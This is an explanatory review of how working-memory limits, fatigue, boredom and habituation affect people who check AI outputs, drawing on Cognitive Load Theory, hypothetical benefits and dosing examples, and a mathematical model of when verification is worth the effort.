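# Cognitive Load, Fatigue and Human Decisions When Working with AI Tools

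## The limits a person brings to work with AI

AI tools draft letters, summarise documents, write software and recommend decisions, and a person usually has to decide what to do with the result. The person can accept the output, check it first, or reject it and do the work another way. Programmers make this choice about generated code, and benefits officers make it about drafted rulings. Anyone who checks an AI system's output or actions before they take effect is a reviewer. How well reviewers do this depends on the time and information they have, and on how much they can attend to and hold in mind at once.

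### Time, information and cognitive capacity

The most obvious limit is time. An AI system can produce an analysis in seconds, but checking it may require reading the original sources, rerunning a calculation or asking a colleague. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) call this mismatch temporal asymmetry in *Managing Verification Debt*, a commentary on AI in scientific research. In their example from mathematics, OpenAI released more than 700 further AI-generated manuscripts while mathematicians were still digesting its long paper on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A short answer may take longer to check than a long summary of familiar material if it rests on an assumption that needs days of investigation.

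More time does not help a reviewer who lacks the right information. An officer without the case file, or without the training to read it, can spend an hour on a drafted ruling and still not know whether it is correct. Celik and Al-Hashimi observe that the same claim can take a specialist a few minutes to check and a beginner several days, and that a researcher from a different field may be unable to judge it at all. A reviewer who cannot judge the output may do better to pass it to somebody else.

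The third limit, cognitive capacity, applies even to an expert with a free afternoon and a complete file, who can still fail to see that the second page of a draft contradicts the ninth. Much of this limit comes from working memory, the small store in which a person holds and combines information for a few seconds while thinking. Cognitive load is the demand a task places on that store at a given moment. (Cognitive Load Theory, which grew out of research on teaching, divides the demand into three types according to where it comes from.)

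The limits also worsen each other. A hurried reviewer has less chance to understand the material, and without that understanding every check takes longer. Time pressure and poor understanding both make accepting an output more attractive, since rejecting it usually means doing the work by hand.

### Working memory and selective attention

For decades, textbooks gave the limit of short-term memory as seven items, a figure from a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that Miller had meant seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and that the real limit averages about four chunks. A chunk is a group of items strongly linked to one another in long-term memory and weakly linked to whatever else the person has in mind. Cowan's example is the letters "fbicbsibmirs", which are twelve separate items unless the reader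 spots FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS and so has only four to remember. Chunking is a large part of why expertise helps with checking. A tax lawyer, for example, may hold a whole rule as one chunk, while a trainee has to keep its five conditions in mind separately.

The measured limit is not always about four items. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* reports spans of around eight digits, close to six concrete words, and only one or two shaded cubes. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes experiments in which people recalled about three chunks once they could no longer rehearse silently. Cowan listed seven rival views, including the view that short-term memory is limited by time rather than by the number of items. He also excluded tasks in which the items stay visible, because people can look again and reload them into memory. A reviewer with the draft and the source open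 side by side can do the same, so the limit applies to how much they can compare before looking back, not to how much they can check in total.

In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) gave people word lists of different lengths and tested them on a word picked at random. People made more errors with longer lists, but they mostly confused the right word with another from the same list and very rarely with a word they had not seen. They remembered the words but lost track of which belonged where. If this result carries over to documents, a reviewer comparing six claims with six sources would remember all of them but pair some of them wrongly. The reviewer could then miss an AI mistake in which a true statement has the wrong citation.

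Working memory limits what information a person can combine, and selective attention, the favouring of some information over the rest, limits what reaches working memory. *Visual attention*, a review from 2026, describes a competition for brain mechanisms of limited capacity, which benefits whatever wins and puts the rest at a disadvantage. People can therefore miss something unexpected in plain view while attending to something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In a well-known experiment, people watched a video and counted the passes of a ball, and about half of them failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes a similar result with experts. In that study, 24 experienced radiologists searched lung scans for nodules, and the last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times larger than the average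 nodule. Twenty did not report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those had looked straight at it.

Written text is closer to what most AI tools produce. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) gave 90 physicians four written radiology reports, with three minutes for each, and asked them to describe any abnormalities. One report contained an out-of-place sentence. Among physicians who were given a quotation from the television series *Doctor Who*, 75.0% noticed it. Among those who were given a normal eye examination in the middle of a passage about bones, only 21.7% did. An AI error usually resembles the eye examination, with the right vocabulary and tone.

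The true detection rate may be higher, since some physicians may have noticed the sentence but not thought it worth writing down. The cause of the misses is also uncertain. In *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) warn that people overlook things at work for many reasons, including rarity, distraction and stopping the search after a first finding, and that a strict test of inattentional blindness needs an object unrelated to the task. Odd sentences were arguably part of the task for physicians who had to look for abnormalities. The reason for a miss makes no difference to the patient, as Hults and colleagues say, but it matters to anyone trying to prevent another.

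### Load, fatigue, boredom and habituation

A reviewer may approve a bad output because it was too complicated to take in, or because the reviewer was tired, bored, or so used to approval requests that they barely noticed this one. These causes develop over different periods and need different remedies, though people tend to call them all "overload" or "fatigue".

High cognitive load begins when a task demands more than working memory can comfortably hold, and it goes away when the task gets simpler or ends.

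Mental fatigue builds up over hours. *Understanding mental fatigue and its detection* describes it as tiredness that follows prolonged, demanding mental work, so a long stretch of high load can cause it. Continuing feels harder, and performance may fall. Researchers disagree about why. On the opportunity-cost account, which *Feeling the force* summarises, fatigue signals that the task is no longer worth the effort compared with other things the mind could be doing, including daydreaming, rather than that a mental resource has run out. Gergelyfi, Jacob and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociation between mental fatigue and motivational state during prolonged mental activity*, tested the related idea that fatigue is just falling motivation. Their volunteers solved Sudoku puzzles for 120 minutes and did a memory task with varying amounts of money at stake. The researchers concluded that fatigue and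 motivation are distinct. The dispute matters in practice because, if fatigue were only a loss of motivation, higher stakes ought to restore careful checking at the end of the day.

Time spent working is an imperfect measure of fatigue. *Computational signatures of exertion and rest underlie moment-to-moment dynamics of subjective perceptions* reports an experiment in which fatigue rose with the effort people exerted but did not rise during rest periods of the same length. The experiment did not test cognitive tasks, so applying its results to desk work is a guess, though a reasonable one. Two reviewers who have both spent three hours at their screens may differ considerably in how tired they are.

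Boredom comes from too little to do. *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task* attributes it to a lack of meaning and a mismatch between what the task demands and what the person could give. Reviewing AI drafts that are nearly always right fits both descriptions. Boredom is also one proposed cause of the vigilance decrement, the decline in people's ability to detect rare signals the longer they keep watch. Making the task easier, which helps when load is high, can make boredom worse.

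Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they meet repeatedly, and it can build up over weeks. The standard definition, which *Habituation to pain* quotes, excludes sensory and motor fatigue. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) observed something like it in 102 students who installed and ranked phone apps every weekday for three weeks. The researchers told them to refuse any app that asked for one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting their photos. The students refused 87% of the risky apps at the start and 64% by the end. They saw about five permission warnings a day, too few to overload or exhaust anyone.

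The students may instead have learned that nothing bad happened, or lost interest in the study. But those whose warnings kept changing in appearance still refused 76% of risky apps at the end, compared with 55% among those who always saw the same design. It is hard to see why the warning's appearance would matter under either explanation. Responses also partly recovered after a day or more without warnings. People may not notice the process in themselves, so self-reports are a poor way to detect it, as Vance and colleagues point out.

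The same confusion arises with AI agents, which carry out actions such as editing files and often ask permission first. When users click through these requests, software makers call it "approval fatigue". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. If the cause is habit or habituation, reducing or varying the requests will help more than a rest break.

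### Reliance and verification

Reliance means acting on an AI system's output, while trust is an attitude towards the system. People may have to rely on a tool they distrust. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experimental studies that distinguished reliance from trust. Overreliance is accepting an output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. Underreliance is studied less, but *The Decision to Verify* (2026) argues that it can do as much harm, for instance when people hesitate to follow predictions substantially more accurate than their own.

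How often someone accepts AI outputs is a poor measure of how well they are doing. For example, an AI might answer three yes-or-no questions, two of them correctly, and a person might accept two of the answers and reverse one. If the reversed answer was wrong, all three final answers are correct, but if it was right, only one is. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that when the AI's accuracy and the person's reliance are both 66.7%, final accuracy can range from 33.3% to 100%.

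Reliance is also hard to measure. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that when a person and an AI give the same answer, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or reached the answer independently. Researchers therefore often ask for the person's own answer first, then show the AI's and count how many people switch. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis used a step-by-step procedure like this, and 20 used novices. In much office work, by contrast, an experienced person reads an AI draft before forming a view.

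Verification is the effort a person spends checking whether an output is correct. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), a simulation study, gives its simulated users three options: do the task alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or use the answer and spend effort verifying it. Separating the last two is useful because an observer can't tell them apart whenever the answer is right.

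Accepting AI output without checking it can be sensible, so an unchecked output is not in itself evidence of laziness or fatigue. A check takes time whether or not it finds anything, and many errors are easy to fix later. Celik and Al-Hashimi want researchers to verify more, but they concede that verifying everything would halt research. They worry about unchecked claims that become the basis for further claims or decisions, and see little danger in a speculative idea that everyone still treats as speculative. A choice that is sensible for a worker may still be bad for the employer. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) shows in a formal model how a tight time budget can push workers into delegation that does not benefit the institution.

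### Sixty decisions in two hours

In a hypothetical case, a benefits officer has 120 minutes to review 60 decisions that an AI system has drafted. Three of the drafts are wrong, but the officer does not know which. A full check takes 6 minutes and always finds any error, so checking every draft would take six hours.

| Use of the 120 minutes | Cases examined | Chance of spotting an error in an examined case | Errors caught on average |
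|---|---|---|---|
| Full checks on 20 random cases | 20 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Two-minute skim of every case | 60 | 40% | 1.2 |
| Full checks on 20 flagged cases that hold 80% of the errors | 20 | 100% | 2.4 |

Twenty random cases are a third of the pile, so on average they contain one of the three errors, but on about 29% of such days the officer would catch none. Skimming does slightly better because it reaches every case, but it would do worse if the detection rate fell below one in three. Using flags catches an average of 2.4 errors in the same time, more than twice as many as random checking. The flags might come from a confidence score or a simple rule about large sums. To catch 2.4 errors by random checking, the officer would need 48 full checks and 288 minutes.

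*Execution and Evaluation* (2026), a study of AI and labour demand, expresses the share of outputs that people can check as their capacity divided by the load. Here that is 120 minutes divided by 360, or one third. The study notes that this constraint does not describe how people distribute their attention across the outputs, but the officer's results depend mostly on that distribution. Checking only flagged cases also has risks. The officer learns nothing about the rest, where a fifth of the errors remain, and if the flags held less than a third of the errors, picking cases at random would catch more.

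In this example, random checks take 120 minutes for each error found, and flagged checks take 50. Neither is worth the time if the typical error is a misspelt street name, but both are worthwhile if it cuts off a family's income. The officer's state can also change how the methods rank. If the skim catches 40% of errors in the first hour but only 20% in the second, it finds 0.9 errors on average, fewer than random checking.

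All these figures are made up, and replacing them with real ones takes several kinds of evidence. Theory can suggest which features of a task or screen should make errors harder to spot. Mathematical models can show when a check is worth the time and effort, given assumptions about error rates and stakes. Measurement studies use questionnaires or signals such as pupil size to examine whether an AI tool raises or lowers the load on its user. Controlled experiments change one thing at a time, such as the deadline, the answer format or the session length, so they can show what causes people to miss errors, though they usually involve novices and modest stakes. Workplace records show what reviewers do when the decisions are real, but seldom why they did it. Surveys and interviews can show whether people feel worn down by AI tools and what they blame for it, but are likely to miss changes that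 people do not notice in themselves, such as habituation.

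## Cognitive Load Theory applied to AI assistance

People who want to make AI output easier to check often borrow from Cognitive Load Theory. Much of the theory applies to reviewing as well as teaching, but some of its advice applies only when the reader is a student.

### How the theory developed

Cognitive load theory began with an experiment that Sweller recalls in *Story of a Research Program*. He gave undergraduates number problems that allowed only two moves and could be solved only by alternating them. The students rarely failed to solve the problems, but very few discovered the rule.

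In *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving*, Sweller (1988) argued that people facing an unfamiliar problem usually compare their current state with their goal, then look for a move that narrows the gap. This method, called means-ends analysis, requires them to keep the current state, the goal, the gap and any subgoals in mind together, which leaves little working memory for acquiring schemas. A schema is a piece of organised knowledge in long-term memory that lets a person treat many details as one thing. Sweller held that schemas are the main difference between expert and novice problem solvers.

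Ten years later, Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (1998), in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, divided cognitive load into three parts. Intrinsic load comes from the task itself, given what the person already knows. Extraneous load comes from how information is presented, so better presentation can remove it. Germane load is the working-memory effort that goes into understanding and learning. In this version the three add up:

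total load = intrinsic load + extraneous load + germane load

Learning suffers when total cognitive load exceeds the capacity of working memory. Teachers should therefore cut extraneous load and, if that leaves room, encourage more germane load, for instance by leaving a worked solution incomplete for students to finish.

Total cognitive load turned out not to be the sum of intrinsic, extraneous and germane load. If germane load replaced the extraneous load that a designer removed, the total would stay the same, but numerous studies found that it fell. A follow-up paper, *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas, 2019), took germane load out of the sum. The total now consists of intrinsic and extraneous load, and "germane" describes the working memory that a person devotes to the intrinsic part.

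For example, a task might impose 5 imaginary units of intrinsic load and 4 of extraneous load, and a redesign might remove 3 of the extraneous units. On the 1998 account, germane load could rise by 3 and keep the total at 9. On the 2019 account, the total falls to 6, and the person can give more of their attention to the substance of the task.

### Element interactivity and expertise

Intrinsic load depends on element interactivity, the number of things a person must consider together because each affects what the others mean. Learning chemical symbols takes a long time but has little interactivity, since a student can learn that Fe is iron without knowing that Cu is copper. English word order has much more, because a student must look at the rest of the phrase to judge the position of one word. In 1998 Sweller and colleagues estimated that people can work on only two or three items at once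 when they have to compare or combine them.

Comparing 40 postal addresses with a register takes a reviewer a long time but is easy, because each address can be checked separately. Deciding whether one contract clause conflicts with two definitions and an exception may take less time but be much harder, because the reviewer has to consider them all together. According to Sweller and colleagues, better presentation typically makes a difference only when this interactivity between elements is high. If that holds for AI output, a new layout for the address list might save time but would not help the reviewer catch many more errors, while a new layout for the contract might.

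As with chunks, the number of elements depends on what the reader already knows. In chess studies that the 1998 paper describes, grand masters who saw a position from a real game for about five seconds could put most of the pieces back correctly, while weaker players could place far fewer. When the pieces were arranged at random, the grand masters did no better than anyone else. Their advantage came from a store of familiar positions, perhaps as many as 100,000, rather than from a larger working memory.

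Tasks are also easier when people already know the rules. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon (1985), cited in the same paper, gave people problems with the same structure but different descriptions. Some versions were 16 times harder than others, but the gap shrank considerably when people memorised the unfamiliar rules before they started.

The chess results suggest a limit to a specialist's advantage in checking AI output, though the experiments were not designed to test this. Experts build their schemas from human work in their field, including how it is usually organized and the mistakes people usually make. If an AI system makes errors that no human colleague would make, the expert may have no schema for them and may have to reason through them much as a novice would.

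### Four effects and what they predict

Researchers have used the theory to explain more than a dozen effects of presentation on learning. Four of them bear closely on AI output.

Split attention occurs when a reader has to combine two sources of information that make no sense apart. The original research used geometry examples that separated the diagram from the solution steps. Students had to hold a step in mind while they searched the diagram for the angle it referred to, and they learned more when the steps appeared on the diagram. An AI summary with its references at the end sets readers a similar task. The theory predicts that reviewers will catch more unsupported claims if the relevant source passage appears next to each claim. However, *Cognitive load theory, educational research, and instructional design* (de Jong, 2009) points out that putting everything in one place can make a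 display unreadable. Thirty source passages squeezed between thirty sentences would probably be worse than a list at the end. A designer could show passages only for the claims on which the decision depends.

Redundancy is the opposite case, where each source makes sense by itself. Chandler and Sweller (1991) showed people how blood flows through the heart and lungs, using a diagram, a text or both. The diagram alone worked better than the diagram with the text, because readers of both spent effort discovering that they contained the same information. AI systems often produce text that states a conclusion, explains it and then restates it in slightly different words. A careful reviewer has to work out whether the two versions mean the same thing. The theory therefore predicts that shorter output will be easier to check if only repetition has been cut.

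That prediction needs some qualification. De Jong cites an experiment by Mayer and Johnson (2008) in which redundant text helped people when it was short and placed near what it described. He also notes that working out how a graph relates to a formula can help people understand both. A reviewer, unlike a student, may also use repetition to find errors. If an AI report gives a total of £4,200 on the first page and £4,700 on the third, the mismatch reveals an error that would have been hidden if the total had appeared only once.

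Transient information, such as speech or animation, disappears before people have finished with it. Sweller and colleagues report that techniques such as letting learners set their own pace or dividing material into segments help with transient information but typically do little for information that remains available. An AI agent's activity log is at least partly transient because it scrolls past while the agent works. A pause button and division into steps should therefore help someone supervising an agent live much more than someone reading a finished document. Supervisors who can scroll back can recover the information, but finding it takes effort and may bring back the problem of split attention.

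Expertise reversal means that help that benefits novices can stop helping, or even do harm, as people gain experience. Experts already have a schema for the material, so an explanation gives them something extra to read and reconcile with what they know. A junior programmer may need a comment on every line of generated code, but those comments may distract a senior programmer. The theory predicts that a fixed level of explanation will suit only some reviewers. However, a person can be an expert in the subject and a novice with the tool. A radiologist may not need to be told what a nodule looks like but might still want to know which nodules the AI system tends to miss. Experiments on explanations can miss this distinction because they usually recruit people with little expertise.

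### A dose recommendation shown two ways

A hypothetical prescription shows how the loads differ. A hospital pharmacist is reviewing an AI system's recommended dose of an invented blood thinner. The rule for the drug is 1 mg per kilogram of body weight twice a day, or once a day if the patient's kidney clearance is below 30 millilitres per minute. A standard formula estimates clearance from the patient's age, sex, weight and blood level of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove. For a woman it is:

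clearance = 0.85 × (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine)

The patient is an 80-year-old woman with a creatinine level of 1.4 mg/dL. She weighs 58 kg, but the AI system used a weight of 68 kg from an old admission note. That weight gives a creatinine clearance of 34, so the system recommends 68 mg twice a day, or 136 mg in total. Her current weight gives a clearance of 29, and the correct dose is 58 mg once a day, less than half the recommended total.

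The four facts interact. A creatinine level of 1.4 means little until the pharmacist combines it with the other three. The patient's weight determines the size of each dose and affects how many she gets.

One version of the output presents all this as prose. The patient's age is in the first sentence, her weight is in a paragraph of medical history, and her creatinine level follows a discussion of why she needs the drug. Her latest measurements are in another window. The pharmacist has to find each value, remember it while switching windows, find the matching entry and compare the two, all while keeping the dosing rule in mind. The pharmacist could easily mix up values, as people mixed up the words in Oberauer's lists.

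The other version puts the same facts beside the source entries:

| Patient fact | Value the AI system used | Latest entry in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 80 |
| Sex | Female | Female |
| Weight | 68 kg | 58 kg |
| Creatinine | 1.4 mg/dL | 1.4 mg/dL |

The wrong weight is now hard to miss. The pharmacist can check each row separately, so the comparison with the record no longer involves much interactivity. The facts and the rule have not changed, so the load that the table removes is extraneous. The intrinsic load remains, because somebody still has to decide whether the dose follows from the four values. An experienced pharmacist might recognise that a small, elderly woman with that creatinine level probably has poor kidney function, and question the second daily dose even in the prose version. A trainee would have to work through the formula, and might also want another column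 explaining how each fact affects the dose, which the experienced pharmacist would not need.

The table helps only with errors that appear in one of its rows. If the patient had a serious bleed last week and the system left it out, the four rows would still match and look reassuring. If a nurse typed the wrong weight into the record, both columns would show the same wrong weight.

*How can artificial intelligence decrease cognitive and work burden* (Gandhi, Classen and colleagues, 2023) makes the general argument that AI in clinical software adds extraneous load and makes unsafe decisions more likely when it fragments information or distracts people, but it presents no new data. Researchers could easily test this directly by giving pharmacists the same recommendations in both formats, with known errors, and counting how many errors they caught.

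### People and AI systems with limited capacity

The AI system in the example also mishandled information when it picked an old weight out of a long record. *Overloaded minds and machines* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to such failures. Fred Paas, one of its four authors, also co-wrote the 1998 and 2019 papers. The paper compares human working memory with an AI model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Both have limited capacity and can hold more when information comes in chunks. One difference the paper notes is human metacognition, a person's awareness of their own thinking.

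Wang and colleagues use this comparison to derive a model they call "bounded agent complementarity", which proposes shifting work between the person and the AI system as the load on each changes. They discuss the model in the context of education, medicine and aviation. They intend it to yield testable predictions about how far AI can extend human thinking and how well a combined human-AI system withstands strain.

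An experiment could test the central idea by having two groups of benefits officers review the same AI-drafted rulings. One group would work with a fixed division of labour. In the other, the software would take over routine comparisons when an officer's load rises, and pass part of a file to the officer when the file becomes too long for the AI system to handle reliably. If load-balancing works, the second group should catch more errors in the same time. If the two groups do equally well, or if the handovers take more effort than they save, that would be evidence against the model.

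The proposal also depends on the two parties becoming overloaded at different times. A long, tangled case file may overload both, leaving neither with spare capacity to help the other. Either people or software must also detect the overload in time. People cannot always rely on metacognition for this, because they do not always notice when their own checking slips, as Vance and colleagues warned in their study of phone permissions. Software would need to measure load continuously, and attempts to estimate it from chat transcripts are at an early stage.

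Researchers disagree about whether AI systems have a comparable limit. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) treats the context window as a working memory with no biological ceiling, which grows with computing power while human attention declines. *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (2025) argues that language models have an attention budget and become overloaded when a task demands too much of it. *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a benchmark that adds irrelevant material to tasks to examine how it interferes with a model's reasoning. The view that models can be overloaded seems closer to the truth, because a model with a large context window does not necessarily use everything in it well. But both 2025 papers are about older models, and current ones may have different limits. The analogy with human memory is also loose, because the two kinds of limit can produce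 similar errors for different reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

### From learning to deciding

In 1998 Sweller and colleagues wrote that learning is the main purpose of a classroom problem and that, except in a test, reaching the answer is not directly relevant. For a reviewer, reaching the right answer is always the goal. A pharmacist checking a dose recommendation, for example, has to make sure the patient gets the right dose, whether or not the pharmacist learns anything from it.

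Some of the theory's advice reverses when the goal is to complete a task rather than to learn. Students learn more from a physics problem when the teacher asks them to calculate as many quantities as they can, instead of one in particular. A pharmacist who did the same with a prescription would waste time, and would do better with a specific instruction to check the patient's weight. The theory also discourages means-ends analysis for students, though it describes the method as an efficient way to solve a problem. The advice on extraneous load should transfer better, because searching for a source takes up working memory whether the reader wants to learn from a claim or approve it.

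Even then, spare capacity does not ensure careful checking. A reviewer can accept an output without understanding it, and Cognitive Load Theory does little to explain when people choose to do this. The 1998 paper reports that students similarly often skip worked examples and return to them only when they get stuck on a problem. A finished AI answer resembles a worked example, but a reviewer who never has to solve the problem may never get stuck, and so may never go back to study the answer. The tidy table of patient facts might even encourage some pharmacists to check less, because it looks as though somebody has already checked the facts.

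The theory is also of little use for understanding long working days. With one exception, which involves using sight and hearing together, the effects in the 1998 paper rest on the assumption that working-memory capacity is fixed. In 2019 Sweller and colleagues listed the depletion of mental resources among the topics for future development. The older effects may help explain why one screen is harder to check than another, but they give no reason to expect the same screen to be harder to check at 5 p.m. than at 9 a.m.

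### When the AI tool removes useful effort

AI tools save people some of the effort through which they learn. *The Cognitive Divergence* argues that people who persistently leave this work to AI will not build the schemas it would have produced, and their skills will decline. Cognitive Load Theory implies that this would make checking AI output harder, because schemas allow an expert to judge a complicated output without strain. A trainee who delegated every dose calculation would still find each one difficult years later.

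The evidence so far is thin. *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) synthesised more than 500 empirical studies and still described the erosion of higher-order thinking by generative AI as a hypothesis. *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?* (Dolan, 2026) reports on another review, which suggests that handing mental tasks to AI can erode specific learned skills but that basic cognitive abilities are probably more resilient. According to that review, much depends on how people use the tools.

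However, one of Cognitive Load Theory's best-supported findings is that novices can learn more by studying worked examples than by solving the same problems themselves. A trainee who studied an AI system's correct and clearly explained dose calculations might therefore learn faster than one who worked through them alone. Because people skip worked examples, the theory recommends completion problems, which are partial solutions that the learner has to finish. An AI tool could similarly fill in the four patient facts and ask the trainee for the clearance, which would be a form of cognitive forcing.

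### Critics and replies

De Jong, an educational researcher at the University of Twente, based his critique on the 35 most cited articles about cognitive load in education, along with more recent work. He accepts that working memory is limited, but he mainly doubts that anyone can tell the three loads apart. Intrinsic load is supposed to be a property of the material, although material imposes no load until someone starts to think about it. Germane load is supposed to be a process in the learner, and he sees no good reason to add the two.

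He also finds the distinction between extraneous and germane load circular, because researchers often decide which type they have observed after seeing the results. When students who practised on more varied problems reported a higher load and then did better on a test, the theorists concluded that the extra load must have been germane. In a later study of fault-finding, varied practice again improved performance, but the students did not report a higher load. Classifying load by its results would also make claims about AI tools impossible to refute, because the load from a tiring explanation would count as germane if reviewers caught more errors and extraneous if they caught fewer.

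Cognitive load is also hard to measure. Many researchers ask people for a single rating of mental effort, but de Jong shows that the wording, scale and timing all vary. The most successful group in one study rated its load at about 3 out of 7, while the least successful group in another rated its load at 2.5. Some researchers ask about effort and others about difficulty, and the two questions can lead to opposite conclusions. A rating from one experiment therefore can't be used to set a limit for reviewers in general. Sweller and colleagues acknowledge that many of the classic experiments did not measure load at all. Researchers predicted that a format would improve learning and, when it did, took the result as support for the theory.

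The theorists have answered some of these points. They removed germane load from the sum, which met the objection to adding it, though they gave conflicting experimental results as their reason. They also point to newer instruments that aim to measure the types of load separately. On self-ratings, the 1998 paper maintained that people can easily rate their mental effort numerically and that the kind of scale makes no difference. This is hard to reconcile with the inconsistencies that de Jong collected. Kalyuga suggested that too much germane load becomes extraneous, and de Jong replied that this contradicts the accepted definition of extraneous load. Mayer (2009), in *Seeking a science of instruction*, called the critique thought-provoking while describing the theory as one of the most influential and most studied in the field.

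A later critique, *Revisiting cognitive load theory*, disputes the theory's advice that learners should begin with worked examples and its claim that they gain little from practising recall of complex material. It cites clear evidence against both, including studies of productive failure, in which students attempt a problem before being taught how to solve it. It also questions the theory's usefulness in medical education and other complex domains, where people also review AI output.

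Writers who apply the theory to AI have added to the confusion over germane load. Gandhi and colleagues tie it to lack of skill, so that it falls as clinicians improve. A hospital would then want less of it, whereas designers following the 1998 theory would try to increase it. *Cognitive Load-Aware Inference* (2025), which applies the theory to language models, and *The Cognitive Divergence* both still add it to the other two loads, years after the theorists stopped doing so. In interface design, Nielsen's *Cognitive Load Is a Budget, Not an Enemy* counts the effort of learning how a product works as germane load because it makes later visits easier. A report that an AI tool "increased germane load" could therefore mean that its users were unskilled, learning their subject or learning the software.

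The distinction between task and presentation is easier to apply. An experimenter can keep the facts and the decision the same, change only the layout, and attribute any difference in detected errors to presentation, without asking participants to divide their mental effort into types.

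## Mathematical models of when checking is worth the effort

A person with spare working memory may still accept an AI output without checking it. Economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of this choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against the errors they might find.

### Why a sensible person stops before certainty

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon objected to theories in which people compare every option and every consequence. He argued that people lack the time, knowledge and mental capacity for that, so they search until they find something good enough. He called reasoning within these limits bounded rationality. The economist Christopher Sims later developed the theory of rational inattention, in which taking in information uses limited attention and people choose how much to take in. The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths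 use the term resource rationality for making the best use of limited time and mental capacity. In their view, a rule of thumb can be the right method if a careful one takes too much effort.

All three ideas imply that thinking takes effort, so a sensible person stops checking before reaching certainty. Suppose another minute of checking has a 2% chance of revealing an error that would cost £200 to fix later. That minute is worth £4 on average, so a reviewer whose time costs £1 a minute should keep checking. Once the reviewer has dealt with the likeliest mistakes, the chance may fall to 0.2%, which makes another minute worth only 40p. The reviewer should then stop, even though an error may remain.

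In Simon's model, a searcher needs only a standard for what counts as good enough. In models of rational inattention, people instead find the best balance between the benefit of information and the attention it takes, which can be a harder problem than the original task. Defenders of these models can reply that people learn roughly the right balance from experience, but a reviewer who never hears about missed errors has little feedback to learn from.

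The effort a model assigns to checking also depends on how it measures information. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, describe Shannon entropy as the standard measure in this field. Entropy is zero when a person is certain and highest when every possibility seems equally likely. Under this measure, an investigation takes more effort the more it is expected to reduce entropy. A reviewer who thinks a draft has a 50% chance of being right faces 1 bit of uncertainty, while one who puts the chance at 95% faces about 0.29 bits, so reaching certainty would take over three times as much effort in the first case. But a benefits officer might need six minutes to read the file either way, so a model that measures the effort directly fits this kind of work better.

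### The delegation and verification model

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* takes that approach. A worker has one task and an AI tool that could do it, and makes two choices. The first, d, is the probability of handing the task to the AI, so 0 means always doing it by hand and 1 means always delegating. The other, s, is the effort the worker puts into verification after delegating, also on a scale from 0 to 1. A detection function, φ(s), gives the chance that this effort reveals an error if there is one. A worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand. The probability of success is:

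success = (1 − d) × p_w + d × p_a + d × (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × p_w

Here p_w is the worker's own success rate and p_a is the AI's. The three terms cover work done by hand, AI output that was right from the start, and AI errors that the worker finds and manages to correct. If using the AI costs nothing, the effort comes to:

cost = (1 − d) × C_w + d × [C_v(s) + (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × C_w]

C_w is the effort of doing the task by hand, and C_v(s) is the effort of checking. The final term is the effort of redoing the task when the worker finds an error.

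With the paper's default values, the worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand and the AI succeeds 65% of the time. A success is worth 8 units to the worker and a failure costs 6, so turning a failure into a success is worth 14. Checking costs 1 unit at full effort and proportionately less below that. Doing the task by hand costs 5 × (1 − β), where β is the worker's efficiency, so a worker with β = 0.5 pays 2.5. The detection function is:

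φ(s) = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + 2αs)

The number α stands for verification reliability, the worker's skill at finding AI errors. Under this function, each extra bit of effort finds fewer errors than the last.

Doing the task by hand gives this worker 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2.5 = 2.0 units. Delegating without checking gives 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1 units. Delegation lowers the success rate by ten percentage points, which reduces the expected payoff by 1.4 units, but it saves 2.5 units of effort.

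Whether to check as well depends on α. Finding an error is worth 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8 units, because the second attempt succeeds only three-quarters of the time and costs 2.5. Since the AI errs 35% of the time, finding every error would be worth 0.35 × 8 = 2.8 units per task. The worker should add effort until the last bit costs as much as it gains:

2.8 × 2α ÷ (1 + 2αs)² = 1

For α = 1, the best effort is about 0.68. The worker then finds 58% of the AI's errors and succeeds about 80% of the time. If α is below about 0.18, even a little checking takes more effort than its benefit justifies, so the worker does not check and succeeds 65% of the time. A worker with α between 0.18 and about 0.47 checks, but still succeeds less often than when doing the task by hand.

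The model covers a single task and does not include fatigue, but doubling the effort checking takes gives a rough picture of a tired reviewer.

| Worker with β = 0.5 | Checking effort | AI errors found | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task done by hand | none | does not apply | 75% |
| Delegation, α below 0.18 | 0 | 0% | 65% |
| Delegation, α = 1 | 0.68 | 58% | 80% |
| Delegation, α = 1, checking costs twice as much | 0.34 | 40% | 76% |
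| Delegation, α = 1, checking and handwork both cost twice as much | 0.19 | 28% | 72% |

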